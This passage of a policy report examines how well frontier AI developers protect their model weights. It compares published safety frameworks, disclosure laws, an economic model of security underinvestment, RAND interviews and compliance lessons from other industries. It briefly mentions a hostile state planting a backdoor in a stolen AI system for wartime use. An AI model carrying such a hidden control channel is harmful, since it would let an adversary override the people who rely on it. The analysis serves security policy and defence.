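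The institute surveyed companies to fill gaps in the public record, asking mainly about whistleblowing, outside safety testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. The institute could not check individual claims, so it had to assume that official reports were truthful.

### What individual developers publish

#### Anthropic

Wang and colleagues found that by 2023 Anthropic was describing two-person controls intended to protect weights. The company went further in May 2025, when it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own and is separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. The company's announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, described more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and an early form of egress limit.

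Stelling and colleagues scored only frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for controls it described elsewhere. The framework they scored, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, detailed the security measures for ASL-2 but gave only general outcomes for ASL-3. It did not define a security target for ASL-4, the next level up.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 had committed the company to pause training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and the rewrite moved away from pausing unilaterally. Those safeguards included security standards, so under the old policy, failing to meet one could in principle have stopped a training run.

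The version of Anthropic's policy in force in April 2026 lets the company justify a decision partly by comparing its "model capabilities and risk mitigations" with those of competitors. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must explicitly approve any decision in which this comparison plays a major role. The comparison could weaken the case for costly security if rivals protect similar models poorly, because a thief could steal one of those instead. A related clause in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without them.

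#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025 according to the Future of Life Institute, sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". Stelling and colleagues found detailed security measures for High models, including independent security audits, but no comparable detail for Critical models, which a thief would most want. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its advice.

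#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ties its security targets to RAND's levels. Its April 2026 framework recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. The company says it is adopting RAND's "security goals and principles" rather than the individual measures RAND lists. This is consistent with RAND's own view of its lists, but it gives outsiders no specific control to check.

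#### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's framework links specific security measures to the capability level of its high-risk models and commits the company to an independent internal audit. Meta's 2025 framework allowed only "a small number of experts" to access models at its highest risk level, without giving a number. Meta's longer framework, published in April 2026, lists identity controls, rate limits and logging as ways to prevent misuse of a released model for hacking. These controls therefore apply to customers rather than to staff who can access the weights.

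xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". A company with hardware keys for every engineer could write that sentence, and so could one that relied on passwords.

#### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which mention security controls for unreleased weights, but by June 2026 it had not published the framework it promised. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no public framework either. All three have signed a Chinese industry pledge to encrypt operational data and enforce access controls, but the pledge covers training and operational data and does not mention weights. DeepSeek's lack of a framework is easier to explain than a closed developer's would be, since anyone can download its R1 model.

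The table combines information from these sources. "Silent" in the last column means a score of zero from Stelling and colleagues, who scored the 2025 versions of the frameworks.

| Developer | Published on weight security | Outside check that security is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-person authorisation; egress limit; insider-risk programme | Independent audits planned but not mandatory |
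| OpenAI | Secure research environment; access limited by job; detailed measures for High models only | Independent security audits for High models |
| Google DeepMind | Access limited by job; RAND levels as targets | Silent |
| Microsoft | Secure research environment; access limited by job; measures tied to capability | Barely mentioned |
| Amazon | Encryption standard; certified key storage | Silent |
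| Meta | Access for "a small number of experts" at the highest risk level | Silent |
| xAI | "Appropriate" standards, with no measures named | Silent |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework |
| DeepSeek | No framework; access controls promised for data | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework; access controls promised for data | No framework |

A blank on one subject may partly reflect the document's purpose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, stresses that each policy takes a distinct approach. Amazon's framework has no outside check that its security measures meet their targets, but it scored 50 percent on a separate criterion for involving external auditors.

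### Before and after SB 53

If California's SB 53 improved disclosure, frameworks should have become more common or more detailed after it took effect in January 2026.

Most of the growth in the number of companies with frameworks came earlier. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 such companies and found that the number had more than doubled that year. Companies had promised frameworks at Seoul in 2024, and some may also have been preparing for the new laws. But six companies that made the Seoul promise, including Mistral, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment.

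Several companies revised their documents around the time the law took effect. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and its title and timing suggest it was a response to legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute still listed frameworks from 2025 for OpenAI and xAI, though either company may have met California's requirement in another document, as Anthropic seems to have done.

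The institute graded companies both before and after the law changed. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI fell from D to F, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades did not change. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes still lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

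It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A company can therefore publish longer documents and weaken its promises in the same year.

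None of this isolates the effect of SB 53, because nobody has scored weight security with the same rubric before and after the law. Wang and colleagues used evidence that stops a year before it took effect, Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks from 2025, and the index does not grade weight security separately. The index also added two indicators and a new panel member between editions.

Over the same period, EU duties also began to apply in August 2025, and increasingly capable models gave developers their own reasons to tighten security. Even a clear improvement in the documents would be hard to interpret, because a developer could write a much better security chapter without changing its access controls.

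### Signatories and non-signatories of the EU code

The EU code of practice names MFA and other controls and, as might be expected, companies that signed it at first glance disclose more about their security than those that did not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed at least the code's security chapter, and Stelling and colleagues gave their frameworks an average score of 38 percent on security measures. Meta, which did not sign, scored 10 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not sign, and they have no framework to score.

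But the gap between Meta and most of the signatories existed before the Commission published the code in July 2025. Using documents from 2024 and earlier, Wang and colleagues had already given Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI an average of 53 percent on weight security, and Meta zero. Signing the code therefore cannot have caused the gap. More likely, companies that already documented their security found the code easier to sign.

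Two signatories also do not fit the pattern. xAI scored zero on security measures, below Meta, and Mistral has no public framework. Both may describe their controls in confidential reports to the AI Office, so public documents are a poor test of the code.

The comparison could not measure the effect of law in any case, because the AI Act's security duty applies to signatories and non-signatories alike.

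### Whether secrecy explains the low scores

Developers have a good reason to say little about their defences. An attacker who learns that a company closely monitors one storage system will look for a copy somewhere else. Wang and colleagues accept that full transparency about weight security could undermine it, and they note that the White House pledge did not require companies to publish evidence on this commitment. A company that scores zero in their audit may therefore still have the control in place.

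Google earned 77 percent of the points across all 30 indicators but only one of the three for weight security. Secrecy would explain why a company that is open about other subjects scores poorly on this one, but so would weak security, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the differences between companies. Amazon, Anthropic and xAI all have reason to fear skilled attackers, yet Amazon published pages of detail, Anthropic named specific controls and xAI gave a single general assurance. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, and infer that others could probably disclose more without harming their security.

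The risk also depends on the kind of fact disclosed. A map of where every copy of the weights is stored would help a thief a great deal. A statement that every account with access to weights needs a hardware key would help much less, because the Frontier Model Forum already publicly recommends phishing-resistant MFA and a competent attacker would expect it. The statement would still be useful to outsiders, because an auditor could test it.

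An auditor can inspect a company's security controls in private and publish only a conclusion, which keeps the details secret. Stelling and colleagues argue that outside audits can hold a company to account even if it makes no firm public commitments. Yet most of the frameworks they scored either do not provide for outside verification of security measures or barely mention it. Companies may commission audits without announcing them, but the need to hide details from attackers does not explain why a framework would not say that an auditor exists.

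Companies don't always follow their published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. They leave to future research whether companies with better frameworks have better practices. Until someone establishes this, a high score is also weak evidence about the controls in place.

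### A leaked assessment of security in place

The most recent outside account of actual security is a Financial Times report from 4 December 2026. It placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the article also cited security assessments describing Chinese and other state-sponsored hackers as significant risks to the companies' models. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

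If the report is accurate, neither company could reliably stop a leading state-backed group. A company "just below" SL3 also could not reliably stop a well-funded criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

The report broadly agrees with Thiergart's May 2025 estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The two accounts would suggest slow progress over a year and a half, but they come from different people and may rest on different methods. Daily Sabah's summary does not identify who made the assessments or which controls they tested. RAND's levels have no official certification, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same company meets SL3.

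On the day of the report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems so they could assess models' capabilities and safety measures. If that access included the systems that hold weights, evaluators could also check the controls there.

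## Why developers may underinvest in security: economic models and interviews

A developer just below SL3, where the leaked assessment placed OpenAI and Anthropic, may have misjudged its risks, or it may have bought exactly as much security as pays for itself. A company weighs the cost of protection against its own losses from a theft, which can be much smaller than the losses to everyone else. Economic models show how large that difference could be, but they depend on figures that nobody has. People in the field described more practical obstacles in interviews, such as missing standards and poor information about attackers.

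### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published an economic model of security spending in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain-language account of the model, explains that a firm should keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

In the model, L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, v is the probability of a breach at its current level of protection, and z is what it spends on additional security. The probability falls as spending rises. One formula Gordon and Loeb proposed for this is:

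S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S is the probability that remains after the firm spends z. Higher values of α and β mean that each dollar removes more risk. Early spending removes the most risk because a sensible firm starts with the most cost-effective fixes, but no amount of spending reduces S to zero.

The firm's expected loss is S × L, and it wants to make the total S × L + z as small as possible. If β is 1, another dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by αvL / (αz + 1)² dollars. The total is lowest when that saving equals one dollar, which gives:

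z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, so the firm should spend nothing extra.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of formula, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of vL, the expected loss before any new spending. Later researchers extended this result to many other formulas and found exceptions. A firm that follows the model will therefore accept some risk of a breach even when it could afford to reduce that risk further.

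### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and money amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent chance of weight theft (v = 0.2) and would lose 2,000 if it happened. Let α = 0.05 and β = 1.

- αvL is 0.05 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 20, and its square root is about 4.47.
- The best spending is (4.47 − 1) / 0.05, or about 69.
- The remaining risk of theft is 0.2 / 4.47, or about 4.5 percent.

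In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the economic model to include losses to other organisations and individuals. Suppose a thief uses the stolen AI model in ways that cost outsiders 18,000, for a total loss to society of 20,000. αvL is then 200, and its square root is about 14.14. The best spending for society as a whole is about 263, which leaves a 1.4 percent risk of theft.

The developer has no financial reason to raise its spending from 69 to 263. The increase would cost it 193 and cut society's expected loss by about 612, but only about 61 of that saving would go to the developer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* concludes that private firms need additional incentives to invest at the socially best level.

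### The missing figures

Nobody knows the true value of any of these inputs. *Investing in Cybersecurity* names the value of the information and the probability of a breach as the model's two most prominent weaknesses. It also says there is no absolute procedure for finding out how much risk each dollar removes.

These problems are worse for model weights than for customer records because there is little history to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Researchers sometimes estimate the cost of a breach from the fall in the victim's share price after the announcement, but this method requires an announced breach. Losses to people outside the company are even harder to estimate because they depend on who steals the model and what it can do.

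The value of α is especially important. The table repeats the example with less effective controls, again in millions of dollars.

| Effectiveness of spending (α) | Best for the developer (loss of 2,000) | Best for society (loss of 20,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Spend 69; 4.5% risk remains | Spend 263; 1.4% risk remains |
| 0.01 | Spend 100; 10% risk remains | Spend 532; 3.2% risk remains |
| 0.002 | Spend nothing; 20% risk remains | Spend 914; 7.1% risk remains |

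The gap between the two columns grows as controls become less effective. The bottom row may be closest to the case of state attackers, since a measure that stops a criminal gang might barely slow a thousand specialists with a billion-dollar budget.

In the model, a firm can also buy security in small increments, but protection against the most capable states requires much larger investments. Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres at SL5 would need tens of billions of dollars, and he thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely without US government support. A developer that expected to lose $2 billion from a theft would not build such a data centre on its own.

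### Security as a cost in research time

Strong controls also slow research. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to copy weights has to wait for it, and a team that moves to isolated machines has to rebuild its tools. Nevo argues that US developers compete so intensely that a company investing heavily in security alone would put itself at a disadvantage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, adds that a developer may invest less if it believes its rivals are not investing.

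In the example, if every dollar spent on security also lost the developer a dollar's worth of research, its best spending would fall from 69 to about 43, and the remaining risk would rise to 6.3 percent.

A rule that applied to all competitors would remove part of this disadvantage, because if every developer lost a month to the same controls, none would fall behind the others. But developers in countries without the rule would gain a month on them, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict US requirements could give competitors in China an advantage.

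The evidence for the race argument is thin. Mitch and colleagues cite a March 2024 *Time* article in which former employees described a lax approach to safety and security at frontier developers and attributed it to a desire not to slow progress. The former employees saw the trade-off from inside, but their accounts don't show how much time any control takes, or whether developers weakened their security as competition increased.

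Competition could also increase spending on security. A thief who would accept any frontier model will probably target the least protected one, so each developer benefits from being harder to rob than its rivals. Developers might even spend more than is best for society, because some of the spending only diverts theft to another company. This effect depends on thieves being able to tell which developer is least protected, and it matters less against a state that can attack several developers at once.

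### Security that buyers and rivals cannot see

Customers can compare the prices of AI services and test their answers, but they cannot easily tell which company protects its weights better. A company therefore has trouble charging more for better protection and loses few sales if its protection is worse. Even well-informed customers might not care much, because the theft of a developer's weights does not by itself expose their data or interrupt their service.

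*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which one AI provider supplies competing businesses that suffer losses when the AI gives harmful or unqualified answers. The formula for these losses has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy found that the provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, while competition generally makes the businesses invest more than would maximise their industry's profits.

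Tsoy's economic model excludes catastrophic risks and does not cover theft, but it is still a useful comparison. The businesses in it have a reason to pay for safer AI because they bear the cost of accidents. They also negotiate the price after the provider has chosen its level of safety, so they can take that level into account. Buyers have much less to lose from weight theft and usually know much less about the provider's precautions against it. If a provider may underinvest even in the safety its customers want, it is likely to underinvest more in weight security.

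Rivals cannot see each other's security either. Several developers might accept slower research if the others did the same, but each would have to trust the others' word. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements reduce the competitive disincentive to invest in security only if firms trust that their peers are held to them too. It is plausible that developers underinvest in security because outsiders cannot see it, but this has not been confirmed empirically. Contracts or prices might show whether large customers already reward developers for guarding their weights.

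### The case that owners already have enough reason

The opposing view is that developers hardly need outside pressure to protect their most valuable asset. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that for many providers "the trained model is the entire product". A competitor with a stolen copy could sell the same service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could endanger a developer's business and erase possibly years of technological advantage.

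A theft could also damage the company's reputation with customers and investors. Mitch and colleagues include this in their summary of the case against government intervention, and add that many frontier developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves. Even Nevo, who wants a national security programme for AI, accepts that companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property.

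Developers' actions give this view some support. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 security controls before the EU's security duty applied and before California passed SB 53. The company may have expected such laws, but no law in force in either place at the time required those controls.

If owners already spend the right amount, making them spend more would be wasteful. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict standards could favour large companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might cause the provider to leave the market.

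A developer's incentive to protect its model weights depends on how much money it would lose if they were stolen. Open models may be less than a year behind, and a rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, so a theft may destroy less value than the development cost suggests. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the loss would be so large. It considers a future in which training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power used to run each model grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year for a model of given ability, and would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model at scale.

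That future is hypothetical, and a thief who wants the model for a few important tasks would not need to run it at scale. But if the developer's own loss in the example fell from 2,000 to 500, its optimal spending would drop to about 25 and the remaining risk would rise to 8.9 percent.

### State attackers and harm to third parties

A developer has the strongest incentive to protect its model weights from thieves who would compete with it. A rival company that sold access to a stolen model would take the developer's customers, and a criminal who published the weights would let anyone do the same.

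A foreign intelligence service might instead use the stolen model in secret, such as to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. The developer would lose no customers and might never find out. Nevo gives the example of an adversary that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control an AI system, for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. State attackers, who are the hardest to stop, can therefore cause the developer only a small loss. In the economic model, a smaller loss reduces the amount worth spending on security. Less effective controls may at first raise that amount, but if they are weak enough, the developer does best to spend nothing, as in the bottom row of the table.

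Theft by a hostile state could still cost the developer business in some cases. The state could pass the weights to its own companies, which might then compete with the developer abroad. A developer with large government contracts could lose them after the theft, even if its other customers stayed.

If criminals used a stolen model to attack third parties such as hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the losses. The developer would bear some only if courts, customers or regulators held it responsible. Developers' own interests therefore give good reason to expect controls against competitors and ordinary criminals, but much less reason to expect as much protection against states as society would want.

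The leaked assessment fits this pattern, since SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not leading state-backed groups. However, each level is also harder to reach than the one before, so a company that cared equally about every attacker could be at the same level.

### What RAND's interviewees wanted from government

To find practical obstacles, Mitch and colleagues conducted 17 interviews from January to March 2025 with people from the US government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity field. They used RAND's security levels to guide the discussion, and asked which controls AI companies found particularly hard to implement and where government could help most.

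The researchers contacted several dozen federal experts, but some were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. They also spoke with "relatively few current employees of AI labs", the people best placed to know which controls their colleagues resist. The interviews can therefore reveal possible obstacles, but not how common each one is among developers.

Based on its interviews, the study recommends that government cooperate with developers by helping to develop technical standards, sharing intelligence about attackers, testing developers' defences with government hackers and helping to vet their staff. These proposals suggest where developers struggle, but they do not rank individual controls by difficulty.

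#### Missing standards

Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's suggested measures for SL2 to SL4 with five established sets of security guidance and found no detailed standard for several important ones. These included confidential computing, egress limits, monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights, and exercises in which a team tries to steal the weights. A security team that wants to introduce one of these measures has to work out for itself how to do it well.

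Developers have asked for help with this. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the US government to develop standards for confidential computing and for AI security in general. Such a public request is better evidence than an outsider's guess, although a company would benefit if the government did some of the work.

Missing standards cannot explain why a developer would lack MFA or least privilege, because both are long-established controls and the Frontier Model Forum has published advice on them for AI developers. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that many important controls for frontier AI, including access controls, are basic to all cybersecurity (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He also called for more work on standards.

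#### Missing threat intelligence

Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies to deal with was confusing. One industry expert said the government shared too much technical detail that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. The study cites an interview with an industry expert on 12 March 2025 for each complaint, so they may all come from one person.

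The complaint about executives matters because executives decide how much to spend. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company needs to know v, the probability of a breach, to set its security budget. Intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign state is targeting AI developers. A company without this information could spend far too little, but it could also spend too much, so better intelligence would not necessarily lead to more security.

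Anthropic has asked for regular cooperation with intelligence agencies and for faster security clearances for people in the AI industry. Mitch and colleagues support better information sharing but warn that too much can overwhelm a security team, and that companies have made little use of some earlier government schemes.

By June 2026, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had joined its voluntary scheme for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. Meserole testified that effective sharing depended on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allows. This suggests legal uncertainty was still a concern more than a year after RAND's interviews, although Meserole represents an industry-supported body.

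### How much evidence each cause has

Cost is a well-supported explanation for why developers fall short of the highest security levels. Bengio and colleagues say that closing the industry's security gaps would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that private companies may lack the resources or information to do it alone. But cost is a poor explanation for missing basic controls, because hardware keys for a few thousand employees would cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a training run.

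Lost productivity is a better explanation for missing basic controls. Some of RAND's experts in 2024 objected to very tight access limits for this reason, and the former employees' accounts also support this explanation. This is testimony from people who know the work, but nobody has published a measurement of how much research time a frontier developer would lose under such limits.

So far, only theoretical arguments support the claim that weak liability causes developers to underinvest in security. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm its stolen weights caused outsiders, its best spending on security in the example would rise from 69 to 263. In practice, a company cannot pay out more than it has, and victims might be unable to prove that a stolen model was used against them.

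Fines have a smaller effect in the example. If a theft automatically led to a fine of $600 million, the EU maximum for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the developer's best spending would rise from $69 million to about $82 million. California's maximum of $1 million would add only about $22,000. But an inspector can impose a fine for a missing control before any theft has happened, which makes leaving out the control expensive even if the developer thinks a theft is unlikely.

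| Proposed cause | Support so far | Controls it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expert assessments and rough estimates | Secure data centres and other SL4 or SL5 measures |
| Friction and competition | Expert opinion; accounts of former employees | Tight access limits, two-person authorisation, isolated machines |
| Missing standards | Comparison of 126 measures; developers' requests | Egress limits, confidential computing, monitoring of weights |
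| Missing threat intelligence | A few interviews; developers' requests | Defences against states |
| Harm to outsiders and weak liability | Economic models and argument | Defences against states and against misuse by criminals |
| Security that buyers cannot see | Argument | Any control that customers cannot check |

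## What happened when other industries made security standards compulsory

Firms in other industries have also spent too little on security, and some regulators responded by making standards compulsory. Mitch and colleagues compared the results in electricity, nuclear power, chemicals, health care, payment cards, cloud computing and defence contracting to find lessons for AI. Some of these regimes punish neglect with fines or public lists of offenders, while others withhold something the firm wants, such as a government contract or an operating licence.

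Little public data exists on how well firms under these rules resist attacks, so Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime produces the best security. Most of the evidence comes from audits, which show whether firms followed the rules. An auditor can find that a firm lacks multi-factor authentication but can't tell how many thefts it would have prevented.

### Electricity before and after 2005

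In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in parts of Canada and the north-eastern United States. Government investigators recommended voluntary reliability measures, which led to an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Power companies depend on each other's electricity when demand is high, so one company that neglects reliability or security can endanger the whole grid.

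For years NERC's standards were voluntary, and it had no legal power to enforce them. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies did not fully follow them. NERC asked for stronger powers. After further blackouts, including the grid's largest, in 2003, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke the standards. The standards are now mandatory. The industry still drafts them, but a federal commission approves them.

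This case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison of voluntary and required standards. The body running the voluntary system wanted enforcement powers, which is good evidence that the system fell short. But Mitch and colleagues give no adherence rates for either period, so the case does not show how much the law improved adherence.

Companies can also comply with standards that are themselves incomplete. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

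### Missing MFA at defence contractors

Defence contracting is the most relevant case for access controls because the rules specifically required MFA and auditors checked for it. Many contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive and can include technical details of weapons. A standard contract clause requires them to protect it with controls listed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including MFA for access to networks that hold the information. The Department of Defense (DoD) at first let contractors attest to their own compliance.

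In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to find out whether contractors were protecting this information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports the results. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 for reasons such as an expired contract or a contract that did not involve this information. They assessed the other nine and one contractor from an earlier audit. One of these ten used government equipment, so the auditors tested nine contractors' own networks.

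The auditors reported that seven of the ten contractors did not enforce MFA. They had initially found gaps on all nine networks they tested. Two contractors did not use MFA on those networks, and seven had not set it up on every workstation. Two of the nine contractors fixed the problem during the audit, which left seven.

Contractors gave the auditors several reasons:

- One said that MFA caused financial hardship for small businesses, and its administrator believed that it was not standard among them.
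- Another considered MFA unnecessary because it had strong physical security at its building, an argument that the EU code of practice also leaves open to developers.
- A third had to configure 200 workstations by hand. The inspector general had already reported its lack of MFA in May 2017, and it had still not finished in November 2018.
- A fourth had acknowledged the gap in a written plan. By February 2019 it reported that 95 percent of its workstations had the software.

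These reasons mostly concern cost and inconvenience, and none of the four contractors claimed that MFA was technically impossible. The fourth contractor's progress also shows why partial adoption is hard to score. Even when 95 percent of machines have MFA, an attacker with a stolen password needs only one of the rest.

Other access controls were missing. Three contractors did not apply least privilege, and three did not produce or review reports of activity on their systems. Six were slow to fix known weaknesses. At one company, 432 of the 638 weaknesses found in a July 2018 scan remained unfixed in September, including 37 rated critical.

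The government had done little to check whether contractors complied. Contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's controls before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. Contractors were formally required to use MFA, but could ignore the requirement for years without anyone noticing.

The auditors did not choose their sample at random, so their results don't show that 70 percent of all contractors lacked MFA. The audit also has no comparison group, and MFA might have been even rarer without the contract clause. It does show that many firms can fail to meet a binding requirement when they attest to their own compliance.

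It also offers some evidence that inspections can speed up adoption, since two contractors closed their gaps during the audit. But the contractor with 200 workstations had still not finished fixing the problem 18 months after auditors first reported it, so an adverse finding may achieve little unless someone follows it up.

MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported on another audit by the inspector general, of ten academic and industry research partners. Four of them did not enforce MFA or strong passwords. That is better than seven in ten, but the organisations were different and the numbers are too small to show a trend.

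### The move to outside assessment and its suspension

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to check contractors' security before they win certain contracts. Mitch and colleagues say that the first version still relied on self-attestation and that the 2019 audit prompted a shift to outside assessors. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) instead says that the programme was meant to require outside assessments from its introduction in 2020, and that a 2021 revision let more contractors assess themselves.

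The revised programme began to appear in contracts in late 2025, starting with a self-assessment phase. The second phase was due on 10 November 2026. It would have required companies that handle controlled unclassified information to undergo an independent assessment as a condition of new contracts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

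The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it took effect, and began a 60-day review. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon then told contracting officers, in a memo of 3 September, to remove requirements for third-party assessments from existing contracts and open tenders. Contractors must still implement NIST's 110 controls, post their self-assessment scores and affirm their compliance every year. MFA is therefore still compulsory, but the government again depends mainly on contractors' own statements that they comply.

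Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) warns that an inaccurate self-assessment can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. This gives contractors a reason to be honest, although someone first has to discover that the assessment is false.

The department justified the suspension by pointing to the burden on small companies. It cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, dropping the outside assessment would save only about a third of the cost, because most of the expense would come from meeting and documenting the standard.

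Quotes vary. At a House hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any necessary fixes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he still opposed lower standards. He and other witnesses wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more accurately, so that companies would not have to protect whole systems because of a few documents.

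In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), former Pentagon chief information officer Arrington also argued against loosening the standard. In October, Federal News Network reported that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The pause was still in place at the time of the November hearing.

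Many contractors say they are continuing despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor, while 21.9 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) suggests this is partly because large contractors can demand certification from their suppliers whatever the government does. Only 23.3 percent of the large contractors surveyed said they were relaxing their demands. But Redspin's vice president is a CMMC assessor, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to answer.

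Because the second phase never started, nobody can yet compare MFA adoption among defence contractors under self-attestation with adoption under compulsory outside assessment.

### Health care, payment cards, cloud services and chemical plants

The other sectors had various problems checking and updating their rules. The figures here come from audits and other studies that Mitch and colleagues report.

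**Health care.** The US law HIPAA requires more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations to protect patients' information. In the law's early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves, and rarely audited one without a complaint or breach report. When it began auditing a sample of organisations without waiting for complaints, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

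The department had too few staff to do much about this. Between 2010 and 2023, complaints and incidents rose sharply while its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent, at one point to 60 people. With a million organisations to cover, that was roughly one investigator for every 17,000. In 2024 the department's inspector general also found that its audits were too narrow to effectively assess the protection of electronic records.

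Banks, merchants and payment processors must meet a payment card security standard written by an industry council. The standard has 12 main requirements, and companies check part of their compliance with tools that scan their networks from outside. Researchers who tested these scanners found that some did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws could still obtain certificates.

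**Cloud services.** The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies. It struggled to process a growing number of applications, and some agencies responded to the delays by using unapproved services. Slow approval can therefore weaken a strict rule, even among the government bodies it is meant to protect.

**Chemical plants.** High-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as theft, access and cybersecurity. GAO found in 2020 that the government had not reviewed or updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years, and that some facilities no longer considered it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the standards. AI security changes much faster than chemical plants do, so guidance on protecting model weights would go out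 of date sooner.

### Named controls, required outcomes and box-ticking

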